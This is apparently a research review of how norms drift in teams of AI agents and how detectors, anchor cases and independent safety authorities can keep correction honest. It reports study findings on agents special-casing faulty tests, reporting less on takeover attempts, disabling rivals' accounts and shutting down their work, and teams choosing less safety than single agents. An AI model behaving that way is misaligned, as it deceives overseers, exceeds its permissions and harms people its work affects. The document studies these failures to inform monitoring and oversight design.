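### Agents that keep quiet

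Reporting also fails if the agents that still follow the rules stay silent. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained organisations of up to nine agents, all running on one model, by giving every member the same reward for the group's results. No agent joined a cyberattack at any point in training, and at every stage at least 99% of those playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. But as training went on, the agents became less likely to tell humans about an attempted takeover or a cyberattack. In a third scenario, about whistleblowing, reporting fell and then recovered.

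Zarov and colleagues suspect that the agents reported less because nothing in their training rewarded reporting, although the experiments do not isolate the cause. Such agents would still refuse to do harm themselves but would not warn the company about the rest of the group. Testing whether each agent refuses to do harm would not reveal the decline in reporting.

The same silence may have occurred outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that shared attack methods on a message board. The foundation had no evidence that any of the agents tried to report or stop the swarm, which does not show that none of them tried.

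### Correct minorities in votes and debates

A vote can go wrong even if nobody means to abuse it. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined six systems in which agents with different medical roles discuss a case and combine their opinions into one answer. It checked 14,400 cases for ten kinds of failure. In one kind, a wrong consensus overrode agents that had the right answer, which happened in 5.11% of the cases audited for it. The systems often relied on how many agents supported an answer, or on conclusions from an earlier round, instead of rechecking the evidence.

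A correct minority was overridden in 5.11% of the audited cases. Many of the cases presumably had no correct minority, so the rate among those that did must be higher. Deference to particular roles was a more common problem, affecting 28.76% of cases, and could lead a system to adopt an answer that fewer agents supported. These rates are approximate because a language model did the auditing, and medical experts who reviewed a sample rejected about a quarter of the failures it had flagged.

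Discussion can eliminate a minority view before the vote. In *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), ten copies of a model answered difficult questions over three rounds, reading one another's reasoning between rounds. In one set-up, which used Qwen2.5-7B and university-level multiple-choice questions, agents adopted their peers' most common answer 85.5% of the time, including cases where that answer was correct. Debate was no more accurate than having each agent revise its own answer alone, and it used two to three times as much text. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes an earlier study by Choi and colleagues that also found no significant difference in accuracy between debating and answering independently when the answers were combined in the same way.

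Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that votes discarded correct answers that at least one agent had given. In the worst set-up, the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly was 32.3 percentage points higher than the share that the vote got right. This gap overstates how often the vote overruled an agent that knew the answer, because some agents are right by luck. If ten agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time. All three models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

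How often agents give in depends partly on who is right. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) reports the following rates for ordinary debate between agents running on Qwen3-8B:

| Questions | Correct minority gives in to a wrong majority | Wrong minority gives in to a correct majority |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 43.3% | 65.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 51.4% | 73.9% |
| Science exams | 22.5% | 74.5% |
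| Common misconceptions | 41.7% | 79.3% |

The minority gave in more often when it was wrong, so these agents were not simply following the majority. A debate method that regulates the relationships between the agents protected correct minorities without making every agent less willing to change its answer. It reduced the first column to between 12.5% and 18.3% and raised the second to between 82.5% and 94.5%.

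Some agents change their answers because of their peers' arguments. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) identifies 487 cases in which an agent kept its answer after reconsidering alone and after seeing only its peers' answers, but changed it after reading their reasoning. This openness to reasoning lets peers correct an agent's mistakes, but also lets them mislead it with plausible explanations of wrong answers.

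When AI agents debate, the initial majority usually wins. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports that when three agents split 2–1 on a question and later agreed, they settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. Adopting that answer was also the most common way they reached a unanimous mistake. After several more rounds, few agents changed their minds, so a longer debate would rarely have helped a correct minority prevail.

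In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), debate outperformed majority voting when most agents had false information, but was no better when only one agent was misinformed. On one set of tasks, a single correctly informed agent produced 48% to 81% of the improvement that three did. A lone agent can evidently persuade a mistaken majority if it knows something the others do not.

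A holdout in a drifted group may lack that advantage. In Vaid's teams, for example, all the agents had the same instructions, so an agent that cited the rule against special-casing in a warning gave the others little new information.

Open votes can also hide agents who privately agree with a holdout. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) tested eight models in 100 scenarios where agents privately opposed a norm. The agents still conformed in public 64% to 94% of the time, and a single open dissenter rarely started a wider change. YS suggests that such simulations exaggerate how stable norms are among people. For a company that runs agents, however, the practical problem is how stable norms are among agents. A secret ballot might reveal their private objections.

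### Fines for the most generous

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had AI agents play the contribution game in which Herrmann and colleagues found that people in some cities fined cooperators. The agents ran on Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. The table shows how much an agent's punishment changed with each extra token it put into the common pot, so positive numbers mean that generous agents received more punishment.

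| Model size, in billions of parameters | All rounds | First round only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Teo found almost no sign that the agents were taking revenge for earlier fines, a likely motive in people. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. Two of the models also punished generous agents in the first round, before there was anything to avenge. Teo therefore calls the behaviour a reflex aimed at whoever contributes most conspicuously. This explanation does not fit the 7-billion-parameter model, which punished low contributors more in the first round and shifted to generous ones only later.

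The pattern is also unstable, reversing in the largest model and changing with the wording of the prompt. Teo asks other researchers to replicate it. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found similar sensitivity in a different game, where swapping the order of the two available actions lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

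The two studies agree more clearly that fines did not raise contributions. In one well-known experiment with people, the option to punish raised final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20. In Teo's groups, final contributions were 0.25 to 2.32 tokens lower with punishment than without it. Bin Tareaf found that contributions fell in four of nine models, and the largest falls tended to be in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

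None of this involved a norm that had drifted. The first-round fines cannot have enforced a group norm, because the group had no history yet. They show only that agents can fine one another for the behaviour a designer wants to encourage.

Muralidharan and colleagues came closer to testing sanctions based on a group's own behaviour. Their agents saw the group's average contribution and then rated one another from −1 to 1. Below-average contributors received low ratings, which weakened their ties to other agents and reduced their chance of starting a group in later rounds. Agents with weak enough ties could lose their place, though this happened to fewer than 1% of agents.

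These ratings used the group as a benchmark but still treated giving more as better. If the group had become stingy, a holdout that kept giving generously would presumably have received good ratings. Peer ratings threaten holdouts mainly when the group disapproves of what they do, such as delaying a task to report a faulty test.

Agents can also punish one another without a formal mechanism for it. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers tested several Claude models by telling three copies of a model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended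 by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

Each of these agents was following its instructions, and the others mistook that for hostility. A drifted team might misread a holdout the same way, since an agent that refuses to special-case a test also makes the task harder to finish. If the team's agents can change accounts and permissions, they might lock it out without a vote.

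### The trade-off between scepticism and openness

How a group treats a lone dissenter depends on how readily its members believe one another, and Anthropic tested two ways that agents can misjudge how far to trust others. In the first experiment, an agent made a series of decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could have found the liar by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports, but nobody warned it that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Sonnet models' accuracy on the route decisions fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

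The second experiment tested whether groups listen to information that only one member has. Four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, and the facts showing that the other was better were split among them. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. The other models' groups did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

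An agent that trusts individual reports too readily will believe a lying scout, while one that trusts the apparent consensus too much will ignore a colleague who has the decisive fact. Anthropic argues that making agents generally more sceptical or more trusting would fix one problem but worsen the other. Suppose an agent hears 100 lone objections, of which 60 are correct and 40 are lies, and cannot tell them apart. If it accepts half of them, it will believe about 30 correct objections and 20 lies, and if it accepts 80%, those numbers rise to about 48 and 32.

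The trade-off is less severe for an agent that can judge which objections are sound. Mythos 5 did better than the other models in both experiments, which would be hard to explain if it were just more trusting or more sceptical. But neither experiment involved a rule that the group had stopped following. In that situation, a team might have accepted the first cheater's excuse because it was trusting, or might dismiss a warning from an agent that still follows the rule because it is sceptical.

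### Has anyone tested the whole sequence?

No published experiment appears to cover the whole sequence, in which a group of agents drifts, its correction mechanism adopts the new behaviour as its standard, and the mechanism then penalises the agents that did not drift. The steps have only separate evidence:

| Step | Closest evidence | What the experiment lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Agents drift from a written rule while others hold out | Vaid's coding teams | Any way for agents to penalise one another |
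| The standard for correction follows the group | Fernandez's simulated detector, and Chen's agents, some of which became more lenient towards a cheater after the group excused it | Penalties for holdouts |
| Agents penalise members for differing from the group | Low ratings in the game by Muralidharan and colleagues | A drifted norm, since the agents with low ratings were the ones that gave less |
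| A mechanism removes or fines agents that behave well | False reports in the simulations by Ye and Steinhardt, and fines in Teo's game | Drift, since the rules stayed fixed |

Vaid's experiments come closest to the full sequence, because the "rejected" label on honest code resembles a mild penalty for not cheating. But the label came from the faulty test, so honest code would have received it even if no agent had ever cheated.

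Evidence for each individual step does not show how often the steps would occur together, because one step can affect the next. Early warnings prevented most of the cheating in some of Vaid's teams, so a group in which honest agents speak up may never drift far enough for the standard to change. Removing those agents first would make that drift more likely.

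## How likely is it that the flagged agent is the aligned one?

When an AI agent behaves unlike the rest of its team, the most likely explanation is usually that it is faulty. It may have misread its instructions, loaded a corrupted memory file or come under an attacker's control. A company that protected every outlier in case it was a holdout, an aligned agent on a team that has drifted, would keep the faulty ones running too. How serious this objection is depends on how common drifted teams, holdouts and faulty agents are. Bayes' rule combines these three rates into the probability that a flagged agent is the aligned one.

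Let *q* be the chance that a team's majority has drifted, *r* the share of holdouts in a drifted team, and *f* the share of faulty agents in a team that has not drifted. If a detector flags every agent in the minority, the chance that a flagged agent is aligned is

*qr* / [*qr* + (1 − *q*)*f*].

Suppose a company runs 1,000 teams of 100 agents, with *r* at 5% and *f* at 2%. If 5% of the teams have drifted, those 50 teams contain 250 holdouts, and the other 950 teams contain 1,900 faulty agents. Only about 12% of the flagged agents are then aligned. If 30% of the teams have drifted, there are 1,500 holdouts and 1,400 faulty agents, and the figure rises to about 52%. The table shows how it changes with other values:

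| Teams that have drifted | 5% holdouts, 2% faulty | 20% holdouts, 2% faulty | 5% holdouts, 10% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 12% | 34% | 3% |
| 10% | 22% | 53% | 5% |
| 30% | 52% | 81% | 18% |
| 50% | 71% | 91% | 33% |

If drift is rare, the objection is right that most flagged agents are faulty. If 5% of agents in drifted teams are holdouts and 2% of agents in other teams are faulty, a flagged agent is more likely to be aligned than faulty only when more than about 29% of teams have drifted.

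The company's decision should also depend on how much harm each mistake would do. At 12%, there are 7.6 faulty agents for every holdout, so removing every flagged agent makes sense unless losing a holdout does more than 7.6 times as much harm as keeping a faulty agent. Losing a holdout could do that much harm if it was the only agent still reporting faulty tests. But a faulty agent with permission to delete customers' data could do more damage than a missing report.

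### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every outlier in a drifted team as a holdout, although some may be faulty. If 2% of the team's agents are faulty, the 52% falls to 43%. The formula also treats every outlier in a sound team as faulty, but some may be honest agents with different evidence.

Real detectors don't flag every outlier either. The detector that used the mean, for example, missed all four holdouts in the team of twenty. If a detector catches holdouts and faulty agents at different rates, *r* and *f* each have to be multiplied by the matching rate.

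The percentages in the table are illustrations, and no single value of *q* suits every team. The value should be low for agents that work separately on tasks with sound tests, and much higher for a team with faulty tests and an accepted cheat in its shared record, as in Vaid's experiments. The same alert can therefore justify replacing an agent in one team and investigating the majority in another.

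### The case for trusting the majority

Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for majorities in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. If every judge is more likely to be right than wrong, and their votes are independent, a larger group is more likely to reach the correct majority. For eleven judges who are each right 70% of the time, the chance is the sum of

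C(11, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(11 − *k*)

for every *k* from 6 to 11, where *k* is the number of judges who are right and C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose them. The sum is about 92%.

Under the theorem, when these judges split ten to one, the lone dissenter is right only about once in 2,000 times, because the other ten would all have to be wrong.

Dissent by itself also does not suggest that the majority has gone wrong. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated that with twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers disagree with the others about 61% of the time. A narrow vote does justify some doubt. With fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but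 only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six.

### Shared mistakes

Condorcet's two conditions, independence and competence, rarely hold together. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that the two are in fundamental tension. Judges who see the same misleading evidence tend to make the same mistake, so their votes are not independent. If we look only at cases with misleading evidence, the votes may be independent, but each judge is then more likely to be wrong than right.

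Suppose that 80% of cases are straightforward and each judge gets 85% of them right, while the other 20% are misleading and each judge gets only 10% of them right. The judges are still right 70% of the time on average. But eleven of them now reach the correct majority about 80% of the time instead of 92%, and adding more judges cannot raise that above 80%. This fits a more modest theorem that Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved, in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. The chance that a lone dissenter is right changes much more. In a ten-to-one split, it is now about 23%, because nearly all the splits in which ten judges are wrong come from misleading cases.

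Imitation can also make drift much more likely. Suppose each of twenty agents has a 10% chance of deciding to special-case faulty tests. If they decide independently, the chance that more than half of them do so is less than one in a million. If nineteen of them copy the first, the chance is 10%. Suppose also that 5% of agents hold out when the group drifts, and 2% are faulty when it doesn't. Copying then raises the chance that a flagged agent is aligned from practically zero to 22%.

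Language models make many of the same mistakes even when they cannot see one another's answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then *k* judges provide about as much information as

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

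independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only about 2.6. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with the 94% that Kohli's simulation predicted for independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

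Choosing one model from each developer did not make the panel more independent, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Kohli took the most common answer among 100 people as correct, so some of the models' "errors" on ambiguous sentences may be reasonable readings. But ambiguity is not the main reason the errors overlap, because the nine models were still worth only about 2.7 independent votes on sentences where at least 80% of the people agreed.

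Kohli's models included GPT-4o and others that are now old, but newer results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

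Voting can still help if the voters have different information. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model in three ways to classify speakers in recordings of city council meetings, giving it different examples each time. Between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were unique to that method, and the majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single method. Voting offers less protection to a team of agents that all read the same record.

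### Discussion and the pull of the right answer

Unlike a vote, discussion gives agents a chance to correct one another. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studied discussion in more than 10,000 communities of AI agents. In most of them, 32 agents running on one of four small models exchanged short messages for eight rounds and could change their answers each round. Some communities chose between two answers to a competition mathematics problem, and each agent had the worked solution to a different problem as its "expertise". Others discussed political statements, with each agent playing a person with a particular background and views.

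On mathematics, discussion improved the groups' accuracy on average. In all four models, groups switched from a wrong majority to a right one more often than the reverse. El and colleagues fitted an equation to the agents' changes of opinion and found that agents with the correct answer had more influence. They estimated that a correct neighbour that an agent tended to agree with influenced it between 11% and 17% more than an incorrect one.

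That advantage could decide a close contest, but it would not save a lone holdout. Leaving aside its own leaning, an agent that hears from ten such neighbours that are wrong would need to hear from about nine or ten that are right to balance them. Many groups probably recovered because their members already leaned towards the correct answer or because enough agents were correct to persuade the rest.

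Opinions moved in a consistent direction in the political discussions, even though the questions had no correct answer. The share of groups with a right-leaning majority rose from 75% to 96% for Gemma, from 52% to 67% for Qwen and from 30% to 37% for GPT-4o-mini, while Llama's stayed at about 53%. GPT-4o-mini's groups started on the left and still moved right, so one could not predict the direction of the shift from the agents' initial opinions.

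The mathematics result comes from an unusual setting in which the prompts told agents to answer by instinct, without working through the problem, and El and colleagues had selected questions on which the models' answers varied. Agents that can check their own reasoning may have less to learn from one another. A further test with GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed that the same kind of equation can predict newer models' changes of opinion, but it did not show that discussion makes them more accurate.

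In *SLMJury* (2026), where small models chose between two verdicts, no debate was more accurate than its strongest member alone. The best debate was right 87.0% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the same model without debate. This is compatible with the mathematics result, because El and colleagues compared each group with its own starting point rather than its best member. A group can improve through discussion and still be less reliable than one of its agents.

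### Are value questions more like mathematics or politics?

The leap-year case looks like a mathematics problem because its instructions give the answer, which is not to special-case tests. An agent can quote this rule and its teammates can check the quotation, but a group that knows the answer may still not act on it. Vaid's warnings named the rule and the faulty test, and most agents still cheated once the check had accepted a teammate's cheat. The agents in the mathematics experiment, by contrast, were not rewarded for choosing the wrong answer.

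An instruction to write "good, practical code" resembles a political question in that several readings are defensible. Discussion may move a team towards whichever reading its model is already biased towards. If no reading is correct, the jury theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that an objectively correct option exists, as Dietrich and Spiekermann point out.

The designers' intentions may make one reading correct even if nobody wrote them down. The theorem would then apply, but only if each agent was more likely than not to interpret those intentions correctly. Agents can check a calculation by reasoning about it, but they cannot work out a designer's unstated wishes with the same certainty. Someone has to ask the designers, because a unanimous vote adds nothing to a single agent's opinion if shared training makes all the agents misread the instruction in the same way.

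Many value questions therefore fall between the two cases. The more specific the instruction, the more likely honest discussion is to correct mistakes. Even then, the majority deserves less trust if its members gain from the behaviour they defend.

### When the majority has adapted

A majority can also leave an old norm because the norm has become wrong. Suppose a team's instructions require one version of an encryption library, and researchers discover that it leaks passwords. Nineteen agents switch to the repaired version, while the twentieth keeps installing the old one. The twentieth looks like a holdout because it still follows its written instructions, but it is only out of date. The other nineteen are doing what the designers wanted the instructions to achieve.

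Such cases lower the odds that a flagged agent is aligned. In the example where 30% of teams had drifted, suppose half of those teams had good reason to move away from their original behaviour. The share of flagged agents that are aligned then falls from 52% to 26%. A change of majority can also be an improvement, as it more often was in the mathematics experiment.

Approval is the most direct evidence of adaptation. If the person responsible for the instructions approved the new library version, the twentieth agent should switch to it. The date of the approval matters, because a manager who approves a practice only after it has spread may just be accepting what the team already does, as NASA's managers did with O-ring damage. A lack of approval is weaker evidence of drift, because an agent that finds a leak at midnight may have good reason to act before anyone can answer, provided that it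 reports what it did.

When nobody has decided which behaviour is right, the agents' reasons can help. "The old version leaks passwords" is a claim about the library that an outsider can check, whereas "the team always does this" and "the check accepted it" only describe the team's behaviour. A persuasive explanation is not enough, because the justifications became more persuasive in some of the chains where Hu and colleagues saw cheating spread. It also helps to check whether the agents' behaviour is limited to the cases their reason covers. If agents return "yes" for 1900 because one customer's old software requires it, they should do so only in that customer's code. If they also special-case unrelated tests, the customer's needs cannot explain their behaviour.

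A company can also test whether the new behaviour depends on imitation. It could give several fresh agents the facts about the leak, but not the team's record. If they choose the repaired version too, the original team probably had a reason beyond following one another. But these agents share the team's training, so their agreement could still reflect a common mistake.

The company should measure outcomes that do not depend on the team's own standard. For example, it can run a security scan to see whether the new library still leaks passwords, and it can test the leap-year function against a correct calendar instead of relying on the acceptance rate. To compare the two approaches fairly, it can give the same tasks to agents that follow the old rule and agents that follow the new practice, then have someone who does not know which agents produced which results assess them.

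Good outcomes can mislead when failures are rare. If a practice has a 4% chance of causing a disaster each time, it has about a 38% chance of succeeding 24 times in a row. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. To detect rare failures like these, the company needs tests that try to make the new practice fail.

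## What keeps correction tied to the intended values?

Tests designed to make a practice fail can expose a team whose norms have drifted, but only if someone outside the team decides what counts as failure. A company can set the right answers before the team has any habits to defend. It can also leave the judging to someone who gains nothing from the team's output.

### Cases with known answers

A written rule is the simplest fixed reference, but someone has to apply it. Companies often use a language model as the judge, and its judgements can change when its developer updates it. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a way to detect this. Before monitoring starts, people label a set of examples, called anchors. The labels never change, and nobody uses the anchors to tune the monitoring. The judge scores the anchors from time to time, and if those scores move, the judge has changed. If only its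 scores for ordinary work fall, the work has changed.

The company with twenty coding agents could test both the agents and the detector on cases where it already knows the right answer, even if it doesn't know which of its working agents are aligned. It could give the agents a task with a faulty test, which they should report, and slip finished work by an honest agent into the team's current work for the detector to check. If the agents special-case the test and the detector clears the honest work, the group has drifted but the detector's standard has not. If the detector flags the honest work, its standard has moved, and the agents it has been flagging may be the ones that have not drifted.

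One case is rarely enough. An agent that special-cases 40% of faulty tests passes one case 60% of the time and five in a row 8% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching an agent that special-cases 5% of them, the company needs 59 cases. The agents should also get these cases as part of their ordinary work, with access to the team's shared record, because an agent tested alone may still give the intended answer. People have to write and label the cases, and replace any whose answers end up in the shared record.

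*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) advises researchers to rerun a fixed set of cases whenever the model or its settings change, and to pause or return to the old version if agreement falls materially. A detector that learns from the group can drift without such an update, so the company should also rerun the cases on a schedule.

Known answers can be used to correct an AI judge that is too strict overall, but its individual verdicts may still be unreliable. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports an exploratory test on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The harshest of the cheaper AI judges wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After the researchers adjusted its scores using 100 essays marked by people, it wrongly failed 10% but now wrongly passed another 16%, so 26% of its decisions were still wrong. A company should not remove an agent based on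 such a judge's verdict alone.

### Why a frozen standard ages

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) notes that anchors show only that a judge is stable, not that it is accurate on new work. Suppose all the known cheats in the company's set return a stored answer for the year 1900. If the agents later learn to alter the calendar library instead, the judge might still mark every old case correctly while missing every new cheat. The company therefore has to keep adding newly labelled examples of current work. The frozen baseline in Fernandez's simulations never faced this problem because the right behaviour never changed.

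The right answer can also change, as it did for the team whose encryption library leaked passwords. But every update to the reference can introduce drift. Suppose the company keeps 100 known cases and allows each update to change no more than five answers. After ten updates, half of the answers could be different, even though every update stayed within the limit. NASA's "in-family" category for foam losses also let small changes add up.

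To prevent this, the company can compare every new version with both the original and the previous one. A named person outside the team should approve each changed answer and record the reason. These checks slow necessary changes, and until a change is approved, the detector may flag agents that have adapted correctly.

### An authority outside the programme

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted to take such decisions away from the people responsible for launching on time. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The board recommended an independent authority that would maintain the shuttle's technical standards, decide which events counted as anomalies and have sole power to grant waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

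NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer, Rex Geveden. According to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005), the shuttle could not fly without his signature. He authorised 44 experts to make decisions in their own fields, and NASA paid for their work from accounts separate from the projects' budgets. Before the first launch after the accident, about 300 waiver requests were pending, compared with 6,000 waivers associated with Columbia. Some people at NASA grumbled privately about how long the reviews took. SpaceRef reported that the task group assessing NASA's return to flight felt the new authority met the intent of the Board's recommendation.

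Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, simulated how the authority might perform over several decades. They ran their model 200 times, varying assumptions about the authority by up to 30%. In more than three quarters of the runs, it kept risk low for a long time. In the rest, it lost credibility, accidents became frequent, and its overwhelmed staff issued many waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

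Even in the successful runs, the authority slowly became less effective, because years without accidents made safety look like a solved problem. Waivers piled up only once risk was already rising fast, so counting them gave little warning, while the number of problems under investigation rose earlier. These results come from a model, not NASA's record, but the researchers also found a weakness in the actual design. The experts had their own budgets and managers, but the engineers who supplied their information still worked for the projects under review.

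In 2006 NASA began to replace this network of experts with authority held by the engineering departments at its centres, but it kept technical decisions separate from programme decisions. According to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*, technical authorities still approve waivers, and their powers pass down from the Administrator through the centre directors. If a technical authority and a programme manager disagree, the dispute moves up one level at a time, if necessary to the Administrator, according to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* limits when engineers who hold both roles may rule on waivers, on the principle that nobody can grade their own work.

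The first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner spacecraft, in 2024, tested these arrangements. *We failed them*, in The Space Review, reports that thrusters had failed on both earlier, uncrewed flights and that NASA had accepted the risk without resolving the cause. Five more thrusters failed as the spacecraft approached the space station. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, quotes the investigators' finding that technical authorities "felt their input was undervalued or ignored" in the debate over how to bring the crew home. Some participants thought they had to show that the spacecraft was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had in 1986. NASA admitted that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions.

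Formal independence evidently did not guarantee influence. But the objections may still have helped, because higher-ranking officials intervened to make sure engineers analysed more data, and NASA then brought Starliner back without a crew. Another thruster failed on the way down, and losing one more would have killed anyone aboard.

### A safety lead in a team of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested whether a similar division of authority helps AI agents. It compared single agents with teams of nine, all running on the same Claude model. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another.

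In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The cost limit allowed only 14 treatments, enough for at most half of the cases. The agents could not meet both targets, so they had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

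In a second task with the same kind of conflict, the agents built a program to pick 50 news articles. The articles were supposed to attract five million views in total, and no more than 5% of them were supposed to be misinformation. Even the 50 most-viewed articles had only about 4.3 million views in total, and 72% of them were misinformation.

Teams usually chose less safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the news task, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore cannot predict how its team will behave from a single agent's test or from a team's results on another task.

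Srinivasan and colleagues had coders review one another's work, paired them with dedicated reviewers, or made the manager the reviewer. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, with or without instructions to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably close it either. A group chat helped some models.

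Two other remedies worked better, especially together. In one, the manager made a coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work, then gave it to every coder along with that coder's part. The table shows the average gain in safety over an ordinary team, in percentage points, across the five models:

| | Sepsis | News |
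|---|---|---|
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The lead alone was enough in the sepsis task but made almost no difference in the news task. The combination was the most reliable across models, although it left Opus 4.6 about 8 points short of the single agent on news.

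Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a shared problem to the others. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, whether any had noticed that it was missing patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. In the sepsis task, Mythos Preview teams did each of these less often than single agents. Some agents that noticed the harm said that another agent should fix it, argued that it needed no fixing, or said nothing.

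Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the average gap in the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4. In the news task it shrank by only 16%, which could have been chance. The behaviours therefore explain the gap much better in the sepsis task than in the news task. Even in the sepsis task, this doesn't prove that they caused the gap, because the researchers chose how to organise each team but only observed whether its agents tested and fixed the program. The specification hardly changed these behaviours, but it seems to have made agents more cautious in their own modules, which may be why it added to the lead.

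These teams had not drifted, because they favoured safety less from the start and no cheat spread from one agent to the next. A safety lead that read the same record as its teammates might pick up their habits, so a company worried about drift should keep the lead outside the team's ordinary work and give it the written rule to apply. Srinivasan and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in a third set of tasks, in which agents wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical projects, and an ethics lead stood outside the usual chain of delegation. With Opus 4.1, where the difference was clear, teams with such a lead wrote more ethical proposals than a single agent did.

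### Checking a flagged agent

Whoever has the authority still needs a rule for handling alerts. An outlier raises a question about the group as well as about the agent, so the company should check both against the fixed reference before it removes or retrains anyone. It can give the same known cases to the flagged agent and to several teammates that the detector did not flag:

| | Teammates pass | Teammates fail |
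|---|---|---|
| **Flagged agent passes** | The difference may be harmless, or the cases may not cover it | The agent is probably a holdout, so keep it and investigate the group |
| **Flagged agent fails** | The agent is probably faulty, so repair or replace it | Investigate the whole team, and check whether the reference is out of date |

In the earlier example of 1,000 teams, 5% of which had drifted, the detector flagged 250 holdouts and 1,900 faulty agents. Suppose 95% of the holdouts pass the known cases but only 10% of the faulty agents do. If the company removes only the agents that fail, it removes 1,710 faulty agents and about 12 holdouts. Holdouts then make up 56% of the roughly 428 flagged agents that remain, up from 12% before the check. Testing the remaining agents' teammates separates most of the holdouts from the faulty agents, because the holdouts come from drifted teams and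 the faulty agents from sound ones.

Testing flagged agents adds work and delay. At five cases each, the 2,150 flagged agents need 10,750 additional tasks, not counting any tests of their teammates. A faulty agent could also do damage while it waits. The company can suspend its permission to delete data or spend money, but should let it keep sending reports to someone outside the team, because if the agent is a holdout, those reports may be the best evidence of what has gone wrong.

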